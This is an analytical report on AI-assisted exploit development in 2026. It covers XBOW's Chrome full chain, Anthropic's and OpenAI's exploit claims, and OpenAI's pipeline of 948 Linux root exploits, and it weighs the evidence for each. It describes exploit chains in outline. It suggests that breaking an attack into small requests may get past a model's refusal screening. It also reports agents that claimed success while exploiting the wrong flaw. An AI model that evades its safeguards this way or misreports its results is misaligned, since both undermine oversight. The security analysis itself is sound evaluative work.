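Maglev treated a number that could change as if it were constant. The flaw gave XBOW control only of the memory inside V8's sandbox. V8's developers had built the sandbox to contain such mistakes, and they assume any attacker will get that control.

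XBOW needed that control for the second stage, which exploited a mistake in Blink, the part of Chrome that lays out and displays web pages, rather than in the V8 sandbox itself. Blink relied on a property that the V8 sandbox deliberately does not enforce, so an attacker with control inside the sandbox could make the image decoder write outside it. The sandbox therefore depends partly on code elsewhere in Chrome, and someone who searched only V8 would have missed this flaw.

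A single write gives an attacker limited control, but it was enough for the third stage. Crashpad runs outside the process sandbox and reads the memory of a crashed renderer, so data in a heavily restricted process can affect one with far more rights. XBOW used an overflow in Crashpad to run code outside the sandbox. An attacker who controlled only an ordinary web page could not have used the Crashpad flaw, but without it the other two flaws would have left the attacker inside the renderer.

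Google rated both the Maglev flaw and the Crashpad flaw High. Chrome's release notes list many High flaws, so a reader could not have known from the ratings that these two were part of a working chain. The Hacker News found no public CVE number for the WebP flaw.

### What the agents and the researchers did

According to Dolan-Gavitt, XBOW ran several campaigns in parallel with narrower goals, rather than asking one agent to produce the whole attack. One campaign searched broadly for vulnerabilities. Others worked on corrupting V8's memory, escaping the V8 sandbox, escaping the process sandbox and combining the stages.

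The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested hypotheses, built proofs of concept and developed exploit stages. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected their searches and decided which parts to join. The Hacker News credits the agents with slightly less, saying they wrote the "first drafts" of the exploit. That wording leaves open who got the drafts to work reliably, which can be a large part of exploit development.

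The team also prepared backup routes and gave each stage a clean interface, so that it could replace one part without rebuilding the rest. When one version of the chain turned out to rely on a flaw that Google already knew about, XBOW replaced that part and kept the others. XBOW presumably needed a new flaw to qualify for the reward. A real attacker might not have needed to replace the old one, since a known flaw still works until users receive the fix.

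A harness might be able to do some of what XBOW's researchers did. The one Kang and colleagues used on old V8 flaws already challenged a model's conclusions and sent it back to work. It is less clear how much a harness could help choose targets and parts, because the researchers had to judge which unfinished lines of work in different areas of Chrome would fit together.

Some coverage left out the researchers' role. The headline of Antipov (2026), *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows*, says that XBOW's AI assembled the chain "on its own". But Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*, which relays an interview in The Register, reports that XBOW researcher Dolan-Gavitt said the team used a good deal of human expertise and judgement. Playtech adds that it would be wrong to conclude that a model could repeat the attack without specialists.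 XBOW has a commercial interest in making its agents look capable, so Dolan-Gavitt's emphasis on human work is fairly credible.

### Six days, after months of work

Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a Chrome full chain would have taken a team of four around six to nine months. XBOW's first submission took two months. In calendar time, the six-day chain was about ten times faster than that submission and 30 to 45 times faster than his estimate for a team without AI.

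All of these figures come from XBOW. The oldest baseline, Dolan-Gavitt's six to nine months, is the weakest because it is his judgement of how long such work used to take, and XBOW did not run a comparison with a team that had no AI. According to Playtech, XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, attributed a similar figure of about six months to a former intelligence-agency specialist. That is some support, but it is second-hand and the specialist is anonymous.

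The comparison with XBOW's own first submission is better because it involves the same company and browser, but it still does not isolate what the model contributed. XBOW set itself the challenge in January, so by August its researchers had spent months learning to attack Chrome and direct agents at it. They may also have had a better model than when they started. The six days measure how quickly a prepared team could build another chain, and a team new to Chrome would probably have needed much longer.

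Another team's experience suggests that XBOW's two months were not unusual for a first AI-assisted chain. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a chain of five Chrome flaws that runs from V8 to the graphics process. The team found its first flaw in March 2026, started on the chain in April and had a reliable exploit by the first week of June. Calif says the whole effort took three months of part-time work, most of it done with Gemini, Claude and Codex, and that AI sped up nearly every stage. Google awarded the team $117,000.

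XBOW's $40,000 is an estimate too, which the company reconstructed from its Codex logs. It covers only the model charges for the six days, not the researchers' pay or any costs from the earlier months. It is far more than the roughly $1,400 that Lee and Brumley spent for each V8 flaw that Mythos Preview exploited, but XBOW's agents also had to find the flaws, escape both sandboxes and work on the backup routes.

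Using the model cost less than a sixth of the reward. For someone who already has the skills, a search like this could pay for itself even if a few attempts failed. A criminal group or an intelligence agency might value a working chain at more than Google pays.

Google took longer to fix the flaws than XBOW took to build the attack. It fixed the Crashpad flaw on 25 August, 18 days after XBOW finished the chain, and the Maglev flaw on 3 September, after 27 days. The WebP fix came in the same series of Chrome 152 updates. The attack needed all three flaws, so the first of these fixes stopped it for users who had updated and restarted Chrome. But XBOW had already shown that it could replace one flaw in the chain with another, and an attacker who worked the same way might have done so again.

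### What Google's award confirms

Google pays large rewards for full exploit chains, although its developers can fix a flaw without seeing an exploit for it. In 2023 the company tripled its reward for the first full chain that researchers submitted within six months. Vumetric's *Google triples reward for Chrome full chain exploits* (2023) quotes Amy Ressler of the Chrome security team, who said such exploits show how attackers might get through Chrome and where broader defences would help. In the WebP case, a report of the decoding mistake alone might not have made it obvious that the mistake offered a way out of the V8 sandbox.

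In April 2026, Google cut its payments for single flaws and dropped bonuses for exploits that stopped at reading and writing memory or at running code. SecurityWeek reports that Google still expected its total payouts to exceed 2025's record $17.1 million. According to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*, a researcher can add up to $250,128 to the full-chain reward by also defeating MiraclePtr, Chrome's defence against use-after-free flaws. XBOW escaped the process sandbox through an overflow, which MiraclePtr is not designed to stop.

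XBOW's $250,000 reward was the first for a full chain under the April rules. In 2025 Google paid the same amount to a researcher known as Micky for a sandbox escape in Mojo, the system that Chrome's processes use to communicate. SecurityWeek reports that Micky's exploit also opened the Calculator and worked 70% to 80% of the time. Micky's reward was for the last stage of an attack, whereas XBOW had to supply every stage.

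The award is good evidence that the chain was real. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* explains that a panel considers a report for a reward only after Google has validated it and fixed the flaw. Google had a strong reason to check before paying its highest reward, and XBOW could not influence the result by choosing its own test. None of the exploits Anthropic counted in its Firefox test had this kind of confirmation from Mozilla.

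We have only XBOW's word for the six days, the $40,000 and the division of work between agents and researchers. Google had no need to check how XBOW produced the chain, because the flaws were equally dangerous however they were found. XBOW may well be right about all of these details, but its announcement contains at least one mistake about the chain. It gave the WebP flaw a CVE number that both Google and Dolan-Gavitt's technical account assign to the Maglev flaw.

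XBOW's demonstration also leaves a little uncertainty about whether the complete chain worked on Chrome Stable, the version most people had. XBOW used a signed copy of Chrome Beta, an official build of the version Google tests before general release. The award does not prove that the chain also worked on Stable, because Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover flaws in the Beta and Dev versions too. Still, Beta is much closer to what people use than the stripped-down JavaScript shell in Anthropic's Firefox test, and the chain had to get through both of Chrome's sandboxes.

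All three flaws had probably reached the Stable version of Chrome. XBOW estimates that about a billion Chrome users on Windows were potentially at risk before the fixes, which makes sense only if Stable contained all three. The dates also support this for the Maglev flaw, which Google fixed in an update nine days after another Stable release of Chrome 152. XBOW says nobody used the flaws against Chrome's users.

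### The same model without XBOW's researchers

OpenAI had itself tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Chromium and Firefox. It reports that the model found flaws and exploit primitives but did not produce a working full chain on its own under the test's conditions. The company concluded that the model was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out a whole attack.

XBOW's result is compatible with that. An unreliable model can still be very useful to a team that needs only one success at each stage and can recognise it, so a low success rate is a poor guide to what experts can do with many agents working at once. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 5.5% in OpenAI's later test on recent V8 flaws. If every attempt had an independent 5.5% chance, 41 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are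 not independent and XBOW's agents had to find their flaws first.

The researchers may not account for all of the difference between the two results. XBOW spent $40,000 on one target and divided the work into separate campaigns. OpenAI's model might have got further with the same budget and structure, even with nobody to redirect it. Measuring what the researchers added would require running the same model without them, on the same budget and with the same campaigns.

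It is also unclear how easily an ordinary customer could have got the same help from the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, unlike the unreleased Claude model behind a Chrome chain that Kumari describes in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*. But OpenAI screens security-related requests, and the model refuses many of them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published three days after XBOW finished, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced work, such as developing exploit chains, in an internal test. It completed 2.0% for approved defenders, whose requests OpenAI does not screen in the same way. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version for vetted users, completed 95.0%.

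XBOW says its agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and they probably couldn't have built the chain if the model had refused nearly everything they asked. XBOW may have had some other arrangement with OpenAI, or the model may refuse less often when the work comes in small pieces. One request in OpenAI's test asked outright for a tool that gets around the Mac's password store, while XBOW's agents spent much of their time reading source code and testing ideas about it, which a defender would also do. If splitting up the work did reduce refusals, the model was more useful to XBOW partly because XBOW's researchers knew how to break an attack into questions.

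OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, and the model found two previously unknown flaws that together could corrupt memory and escape the V8 sandbox. OpenAI's researchers validated and reported them, and Google fixed the first, CVE-2026-15903. The flaws could have served as the first two of the three stages in a chain like XBOW's.

XBOW's chain is strong evidence that, by August 2026, a publicly available model could give experts the parts of a working attack on a current version of Chrome. XBOW's researchers were involved from choosing the targets to assembling the final chain, so the case is not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol would have built it alone.

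## Anthropic's exploit chains, April and October 2026

Anthropic claimed similar results with less human help four months before XBOW finished its Chrome chain. On 7 April 2026, alongside the Firefox tests, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major browser when a user told it to. On 27 October, the company described five more attacks, which it credited to an unreleased model. Outsiders could confirm parts of both announcements, but mostly the flaws rather than the work of turning them into attacks.

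### The April claims

The most ambitious claim was a browser exploit that combined four flaws to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. Carlini and colleagues did not name the browser. They say that, without help, Mythos Preview found the flaws it needed to read and write memory in several browsers and built a first exploit from them. Anthropic's researchers then "worked with" the model to make the exploits more serious. They extended one so that a malicious site could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. They combined another with a sandbox escape and a local privilege escalation, so that a web page could let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel. XBOW's chain escaped Chrome but did not reach the kernel.

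On Linux, Mythos Preview went from an ordinary user account to root by combining two, three or sometimes four flaws. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen such exploits. They explain that a single kernel flaw often allows only one forbidden action. In one case, the model used one flaw to get past address randomisation, a second to read kernel memory and a third to write to it.

Many of the Linux flaws could be triggered over the network, but Mythos Preview had not managed to exploit any of them remotely after several thousand scans of the code. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. The model also failed to exploit a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on a shared computer, even though the flaw let one virtual machine write to the host's memory.

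Mythos Preview did succeed in a remote attack on FreeBSD, another open-source operating system. It exploited CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the NFS server, which shares files over a network and runs inside the kernel. The flaw let an attacker with no account on the machine gain root. The researchers had asked the model to find a vulnerability and write exploits so that they could report the most serious ones. After going through hundreds of files over several hours, it produced a complete exploit with no human help after the first request.

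The exploit was easier to write than that result suggests, and Carlini and colleagues call it relatively straightforward. The compiler had not added its usual overflow check to the faulty function, and FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's address. Carlini and colleagues say every exploit in their post worked with all defences on, but the defences that would normally have mattered did not apply here. The exploit is therefore better evidence that the model could work alone than that it could defeat strong mitigations. It affected only machines running the NFS server.

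They also say they might have assumed from the source code that the usual overflow check would make the flaw unexploitable, and they learned otherwise only because the model tried to exploit it.

### What outsiders could check in April

The FreeBSD flaw was public, and Carlini and colleagues explained how the exploit worked. A separate security company had shown that the older Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaw with human guidance, which is good independent evidence that it was exploitable. Only Anthropic could say whether Mythos Preview had worked alone.

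Anthropic withheld the details of its browser exploits because developers had not yet fixed the flaws. It withheld most of the new Linux exploits because those flaws were also unfixed or had been fixed very recently. Fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found were fully patched.

In place of the missing details, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its reports and exploits. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and even a small change to the document produces a different code. Anthropic promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw, and anyone can then check that it matches the hash from April. A match would show that Anthropic had not written the document afterwards, but someone would still have to run the exploit to confirm that it works.

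Carlini and colleagues instead gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux memory flaws from 2024 and 2025, and it chose 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts to turn these into privilege escalations succeeded, so it exploited at least 21 of the original 100. The two exploits they published need a network-administration permission that most hardened machines do not give to ordinary users, so neither would count as an attack on a target in its default configuration.

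Anthropic also tested how well Mythos Preview could build exploits by working backwards from recent security patches. The model built code-execution exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox patches (44%). It also built complete chains from a low-privilege account to full control of the system for 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches (38%), without Windows source code. Such exploits work only on unpatched machines, but the Windows results show that Anthropic's claims about kernel privilege escalation did not depend on a few favourable Linux flaws.

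### The five October attacks

By October, Anthropic could describe whole attacks. Its *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) says an "unreleased, internal research model" had found the flaws over the previous few months. The post calls all five attacks chains, but they differ greatly in what an attacker needs and gains.

| Target | Where the attacker starts | Result | Main limit |
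|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on macOS | A web page | Code execution outside Chrome's sandboxes | The victim has to open the page |
| Safari | A web page | Access to data from other sites | No code execution |
| Android | A locked phone | Photos and other personal data | The attacker must have the phone |
| Windows | The network | A crash | No code execution or data theft |
| Linux | The network | Root | The server must use a particular network feature |

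The Chrome attack is the closest to XBOW's. It used one V8 flaw to corrupt memory and a second to escape the V8 sandbox, which led to control of the renderer. A timing error in CacheStorage, a component that stores web content, then leaked memory from the privileged browser process. Finally, a use-after-free in Chrome's FedCM login feature allowed code to run outside the process sandbox. TuttoTech.net's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that loading the attack page on a Mac with a standard Chrome setup opened the Calculator within seconds, without another click.

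The CacheStorage leak revealed the browser process's memory layout, which the final stage needed. MiraclePtr is meant to block attacks like that final stage. The FedCM flaw may have been in code that MiraclePtr does not cover, or the model may have bypassed MiraclePtr, which would be the stronger result.

Anthropic's model did not need code execution to do serious damage in Safari. It joined several flaws to read and change the browser's memory, and then switched off the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. A malicious page could then read the victim's history and cookies, and send requests to sites where the victim was logged in. It could have seen the contents of an email account or a bank account. By the definition used here, this is a full chain if the attacker's goal is the victim's data, though it did not give the attacker control of the device.

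The Android attack requires stealing the phone and connecting to it by USB. The model combined three flaws in the checks that protect data on a locked phone, and researchers tested the result on a real Pixel 9. The flaws were logic errors rather than memory errors, so the exploit did not have to get past address randomisation. Kumari reports that some were in open-source parts of Android and others in Google Play services, which is proprietary. The model had to study Play services without its source code.

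The model had no source code for Windows either. According to IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali contro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows*, Anthropic supplied the compiled files and standard tools for analysing them. The model wrote its own version of the relevant component in the C programming language and checked it against the original. It found that an attacker could crash a server by sending a few packets to the part of Windows that answers requests in HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. Repeating the attack could keep the server offline. Anthropic estimates that several million such servers are probably exposed to the internet. The attack uses only one flaw and ends in a crash, so it is weak evidence about exploitation and no evidence about chaining.

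The date of the Windows fix also complicates any comparison between the April and October announcements. Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2026-33096, in April 2026, according to IT之家's *Claude AI 找漏洞实战*, so Anthropic must have found it by about the time it announced Mythos Preview. The unreleased model may already have been running, or the October post may include work that began with another model. In either case, the two announcements should not be read as tests of two models six months apart.

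The Linux attack differs most from the April results. Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any Linux flaw over the network, but the October attack did so and ran commands as root, with no password and no action by a user. In Anthropic's test, it took about 53 minutes on average. The attack works only if the server uses a particular network feature, so not every Linux machine in its default configuration is vulnerable. The improvement may reflect a stronger model, or the model may have found a flaw that was easier to exploit than any it had in April.

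### Why 62 Chrome flaws make a chain easier

The Chrome chain came out of a much larger search. Anthropic says Google has assigned 62 CVE numbers to the flaws Anthropic reported in Chrome, all rated High or Critical, and had fixed them all by Chrome 156. Thirteen were sandbox escapes, an attacker could have used 21 others to compromise the renderer, and the remaining 28 had other effects.

A chain needs a flaw of the right kind at every stage. An attacker who has only one renderer flaw and one sandbox escape must make both work, separately and together. An attacker with 21 renderer flaws and 13 sandbox escapes has 273 possible pairs and can pick the easiest.

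Having more flaws to try can greatly raise the odds of completing both stages. Suppose, for illustration, that each flaw had an independent 10% chance of leading to a usable exploit. With one renderer flaw and one sandbox escape, the chance of completing both stages would be 1%. With 21 renderer flaws, the chance of at least one usable exploit would be 89%, and with 13 sandbox escapes it would be 75%. The chance of having both would then be about 66%, even though no individual flaw would be any easier to exploit.

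Real chains are harder than this calculation implies. Similar flaws tend to fail for the same reasons, so their chances are not independent. Google fixed the 62 flaws over time, and some may never have been present in the same version of Chrome. The calculation also leaves out the V8 sandbox, and even two working exploits may not fit together. Still, most of the advantage of having many flaws remains. In the Firefox tests, Mythos Preview got nearly all of its successes from two convenient flaws, which it could choose only because it had many available.

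A large stock of flaws also supplies replacements, like the one XBOW needed, if a browser update fixes a flaw used in a finished chain. IlSoftware.it reports that Anthropic found considerably more flaws when it used more computing power and ran several agents with different approaches. Some agents went through the code one function at a time, while others started from the data an attacker might want and looked for a way to reach it. When the agents confirmed a flaw, Anthropic had them search for similar mistakes elsewhere, much as Big Sleep did with old fixes. Other companies are also building stocks. According to Kumari, OpenAI's researchers have found five exploitable flaws in V8 and more than ten in Safari's engine.

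Anthropic classified 34 Chrome flaws by what an attacker could do with them and demonstrated one exploit chain. Classifying flaws is different from building exploits for them, so these figures do not show how often a flaw leads to a working exploit. A company describing its model's abilities will also naturally choose its best example to demonstrate.

### How much the model did alone

Anthropic says the October attacks required little human involvement. According to IT之家, researchers gave the model an initial prompt, and it then found the flaws and wrote the exploits itself. TuttoTech.net says the Chrome chain followed "some initial indications" and objects that Anthropic has not described what people contributed at each step. The objection is serious because an initial prompt could be just a request to find a vulnerability in Chrome, or it could include the components to search and the order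 in which to attack them. XBOW's researchers made decisions of the second kind.

The April post's summary says that Mythos Preview "wrote" the four-flaw browser exploit. In their more detailed discussion of browser exploits, however, Carlini and colleagues say that the model found the first primitives on its own and that the researchers then worked with it to add the more serious stages. For FreeBSD, they explain what they asked for and say that no person took part afterwards. Unlike the phrase "little human involvement," that account is specific enough for anyone with access to the model to test.

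Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* describes an outside experiment that suggests what that phrase might cover. A researcher used a publicly available Claude model to attack the copy of Chrome inside the Discord chat program. He taught the model nothing about V8 or exploitation, but over a week he spent about 20 hours noticing when it was stuck, ending hopeless sessions and steering it towards more promising approaches. The model used 2.3 billion tokens, which cost $2,283, and eventually produced an exploit that opened the Calculator.

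Discord was a much easier target than Anthropic's. Its copy of Chrome was nine major versions old and had no process sandbox around its main window, so the attack needed two flaws instead of three, and the V8 flaw was already known. The researcher thought attacking a sandboxed program was possible in theory but had run out of patience. He supplied no exploit-writing knowledge, so human involvement was small by that standard, but the attack would have failed without him.

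Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports that Anthropic ends its October post with the much broader claim that anyone can now develop exploits like these without human intervention. The best support comes from April, when Carlini and colleagues said that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview for a remote exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. This is decent evidence that a user of a strong enough model does not need to know how to write exploits. It does not show that anyone can develop them, because the engineers worked at the company that made the model, and the model behind the October attacks was not public.

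That restriction also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* points out that the company published the results alone and that there is no evidence that anyone has independently replicated them. Anthropic could answer that releasing the model or the full exploits would help attackers, which is a good reason for secrecy but does not support the claims. The company could let a few trusted outsiders run the model on a new target and record every human instruction, which would settle most of the argument without a public release.

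Other sceptics have argued that Anthropic's models are less special than they seem. After the April announcement, the security company AISLE reported that small, freely available models could detect several of the same flaws. Fortune (2026) notes that AISLE had shown those models the faulty sections of code, which removed most of the search. A researcher writing for APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, answers part of that objection to AISLE's test. He says he replicated such discoveries with ordinary commercial models in a harness designed for finding vulnerabilities.

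Both results concern finding flaws. If they are right, many groups could build up a stock of flaws like Anthropic's, but they would still have to turn them into exploits. Mythos Preview's advantage was much greater at turning flaws into exploits, both in the Firefox tests and in ExploitBench.

### What the vendors' records confirm

When a vendor fixes a flaw and credits Anthropic, it confirms that the flaw was real and that Anthropic reported it, but not that an exploit worked or that a model did most of the work. Google confirmed more than this when it rewarded XBOW for a complete exploit chain.

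Google released Chrome 156 on 20 October, and its release notes credit Anthropic researchers "assisted by Claude" with finding several flaws. This wording gives the model a smaller role than Anthropic's account does. But it may only be a convention for credits, so it is weak evidence about who did what.

IlSoftware.it's examples from those notes are in components such as Accessibility, ServiceWorker and PDF, none of which appears in the demonstrated chain. Anthropic's disclosure rules may explain why. Mynavi News says Anthropic gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and waits 45 days after the patch before publishing technical details. If Anthropic followed that rule for the chain, Google had fixed all four flaws by about 12 September, well before Chrome 156.

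Apple's records give the Safari claim similar support. Apple fixed the central flaw in version 26.5.2 of its iPhone and iPad software and credited Anthropic's researchers and Claude. IlSoftware.it identifies one of the credited flaws in Safari's engine as CVE-2026-43715. Credit for a flaw in the engine shows that Anthropic had found at least part of what it would need to switch off the same-origin policy, but not that the model could do so.

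Anthropic and the public CVE entry probably describe the same Windows flaw in different words. Anthropic describes it as an error in how the Windows kernel handles QUIC, the network protocol that HTTP/3 uses, while the CVE entry places it in HTTP.sys. According to IlSoftware.it, HTTP.sys is the Windows driver in which the faulty QUIC handling takes place.

The Android fix is harder to confirm. Mynavi News reports that The Hacker News, in *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), could not find a matching fix in public records, although Anthropic says Google has dealt with the problem. Part of the chain was in proprietary software, which a company can change without leaving a public trace, so the missing record is not strong evidence against Anthropic's claim. But without that record, the Android attack has the least outside support of the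 five.

Linux's developers have fixed CVE-2026-98432 in the main kernel and in the older versions they still maintain. The fix confirms that the flaw exists, but not that the remote root exploit works. Most servers get their kernel from a distribution such as Ubuntu, and distributions have adopted the fix at different speeds, so administrators have to check whether theirs includes it.

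## OpenAI's 948 root exploits for the Linux kernel, October 2026

OpenAI published *A thousand fewer paths to root* on 4 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic's post describing one attack on Linux. *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run of an automated pipeline using OpenAI's "cyber model" found, confirmed and wrote patches for 948 local privilege escalation flaws in the Linux kernel, for $1.2 million.

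OpenAI had not yet released the model. The next day it offered GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security research, to a small group of vetted customers. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* attributes exploits for the same 948 flaws to GPT-6 Cyber. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rates the security abilities of GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the highest level in its safety framework.

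### From 40 million lines of code to 948 flaws

The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) explains that a first group of agents picked out the parts that an ordinary user can reach and that matter for security. They kept about 7% of the kernel, or 2.8 million lines in 5,034 pieces, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. A second group read this code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.

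That was too many for OpenAI's researchers to check by hand, so other agents tried to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine. They triggered 1,724 in 30 hours. Exploit-writing agents then worked on the most promising ones, targeting machines that ran the latest kernel and a stock desktop system from a common Linux distribution, with its standard protections on. These agents produced 1,169 working root exploits and 291 proofs of concept for information leaks. Some of the exploits used the same flaw. According to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*, OpenAI grouped them by the patch that would fix them, which left 948 distinct flaws.

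| Stage | Result | Share of the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 2,308 possible flaws | Not applicable |
| Reproduction | 1,724 flaws triggered | 74.7% |
| Exploitation | 1,169 root exploits | 67.8%, if agents tried all 1,724 |
| Grouping | 948 distinct flaws | 81.1% |

The 584 findings that the agents could not reproduce were not all false alarms. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* attributes only 3% to mistakes in the model's analysis. It is unclear whether that means 3% of the 584 (about 18) or of all 2,308 (about 70). Some of the others may be real flaws that need particular hardware or precise timing to reproduce.

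The share of flaws that the model turned into exploits is harder to work out. OpenAI ended with root exploits for 948 distinct flaws, which is 41.1% of the 2,308 candidates and 55.0% of the 1,724 that agents reproduced. Both percentages probably understate the model's success rate, because only the most promising flaws went on to the exploit stage. Help Net Security does not report how many did. The 1,724 may also include duplicates, since OpenAI grouped the findings only after it had the exploits. If 1,300 distinct flaws had gone on to that stage, for example, the rate would be 73%.

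A high rate among these flaws would not mean that most kernel flaws lead to root, because the agents had already excluded 93% of the code and then the less promising flaws in the rest. It is also unclear how many tries each flaw received or how often each finished exploit works, so the total could count unreliable exploits the same as reliable ones.

### What each exploit cost

The run cost $1,213,430 in model usage charges, or about $1,280 for each distinct flaw with an exploit. This includes the agents' failed attempts but not the pay of the researchers who reviewed the results. The scan and manual analysis together took ten days.

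In July, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 root exploits for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO, or about $3,095 each. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, both models used the same research harness, so the harness does not explain the difference. Higher spending accounts for part of it. OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much in October, enough for about 390 exploits at July's price, but the newer model produced more than twice that number.

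The improvement looks smaller on ExploitGym, which tests only exploitation. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The kernel comparison used a different pair of models, which may explain some of the difference. Modest improvements at each stage of a pipeline can also multiply into a large one. A model that was 1.5 times as good at finding flaws, reproducing them and exploiting them would produce about 3.4 times as many exploits. An earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had developed 24 root exploits, but TechRadar does not give their cost, so they show little about the trend in cost.

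OpenAI also tested the pipeline on a harder target adapted from kernelCTF, a competition in which Google pays for exploits against the Linux kernel. The competition's kernel has extra defences and exposes fewer features to an attacker. In 112 hours, at a cost of $32,936, the agents produced 21 root exploits and 25 proofs of concept for information leaks.

That comes to about $1,568 per root exploit, only 23% more than on the stock desktop. If the comparison is fair, the extra defences raised the cost of an exploit only slightly. But the agents may have started with flaws from an earlier search, in which case the $32,936 would leave out the cost of that search. OpenAI also spent less than 3% of what it spent on the main run, so the small number of exploits does not show that few usable flaws were left. With a larger budget, the agents might have produced many more exploits or quickly run out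 of flaws they could reach.

By comparison, kernelCTF has accepted 26 zero-day root exploits from all entrants in 2026. OpenAI estimates that its 21 would earn about $1.5 million if Google accepted them too. So far they have succeeded only on OpenAI's own version of the target, so acceptance would be valuable evidence, as Google's reward was for XBOW's Chrome chain.

OpenAI also estimated the value of the main run's 948 exploits at $18.9 million to $66.3 million, based on what two hacking contests have paid for a Linux root exploit ($20,000 at Pwn2Own and $70,000 at TyphoonPWN). No contest would pay its usual price 948 times, and some of the flaws were already public, so the estimate is more useful as a measure of what human work has been worth than of what the exploits would sell for. An exploit from the pipeline cost $1,280, about a sixteenth of the Pwn2Own prize.

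### Ten techniques that experts had not seen

OpenAI's researchers examined a sample of 166 exploits and found ten techniques that they believed were new. They showed these to outside experts in kernel exploitation, who had not seen them either. ENTER.CO reports that five were data-only techniques and one involved type confusion. In a data-only attack, the attacker changes data the kernel relies on, such as its record of what a user may do. The attack does not redirect the kernel to other instructions, so defences that check which instructions run next do not stop it.

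Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied 121 public kernel exploits from 2015 onwards and identified 64 recurring attack vectors. Ten new techniques would be a sizeable addition to that list, although an "attack vector" in their study may be broader than a "technique" in OpenAI's.

In the earlier tests on QuickJS and in ExploitGym, models mostly got past defences through weaknesses that exploit writers already knew, which defenders can prepare for. If the ten techniques are new, a model can also get past a defence in ways its designers have not considered. The experts' opinion is good evidence that the techniques are new, but they could only compare them with what they knew, and government teams and companies that sell exploits keep their best methods secret. OpenAI has also withheld the details for safety reasons, so nobody else can judge whether the techniques are new in principle or variations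 on old ones.

The sample contains 166 exploits, the same number of root exploits that GPT-5.6 Sol produced in July. The match may be a coincidence, but if OpenAI's researchers found the techniques in the July exploits, the techniques came from the older model.

### Twenty exploits for the wrong flaw

In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of these had reached root through a different zero-day from the one the agent was supposed to exploit. ExploitGym's agents had also exploited vulnerabilities other than the ones they were assigned.

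The mistake mattered because OpenAI was trying to count flaws and fix them. If an agent was given flaw A but got root through flaw B, OpenAI would report A as more dangerous than anyone had shown it to be, and a patch for A would leave the exploit working. B might go unreported. If another agent had also exploited B, the total number of exploitable flaws would be one too high.

A test that looks only for root access cannot catch exploits that use a flaw other than the assigned one, since all 20 exploits did gain root access. A simple additional test is to fix the assigned flaw and rerun the exploit. If it still works, it must be using something else. OpenAI tightened the rules of the task and added an independent check that each exploit uses the right flaw, though Help Net Security does not describe how the check works.

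Grouping exploits by patch gives some further protection against double counting, but the count can still be too low if one broad patch stops exploits for two separate flaws, or too high if two narrow patches address the same mistake. The figure of 948 is therefore a careful estimate. If one in ten of the 1,169 exploits had still used the wrong flaw in October, about 117 would have been affected, but all 1,169 would still have given root access.

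### An hour for Copy Fail, and a race for STAR Labs

Individual flaws can differ widely from the $1,280 average, as two other kernel flaws that people found with AI's help in 2026 suggest.

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) became public on 29 April. Bugcrowd says Xint Code, an AI system from the security company Theori, found it in about an hour from a single prompt. It is a logic flaw that lets an ordinary user change the kernel's in-memory copies of files. The kernel and other programs rely on those copies, so a user who can change them is very close to having root access. The attacker does not have to win a timing race. The public exploit is a 732-byte Python script that works on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE. The flaw had been in all the major distributions since 2017.

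The Stack's *Linux bug "Copy Fail"* quotes a description of the exploit as "very stable and straightforward". Most of the work in exploiting a flaw like this is finding it, and an expert could learn nearly everything about how dangerous it is from a good written report.

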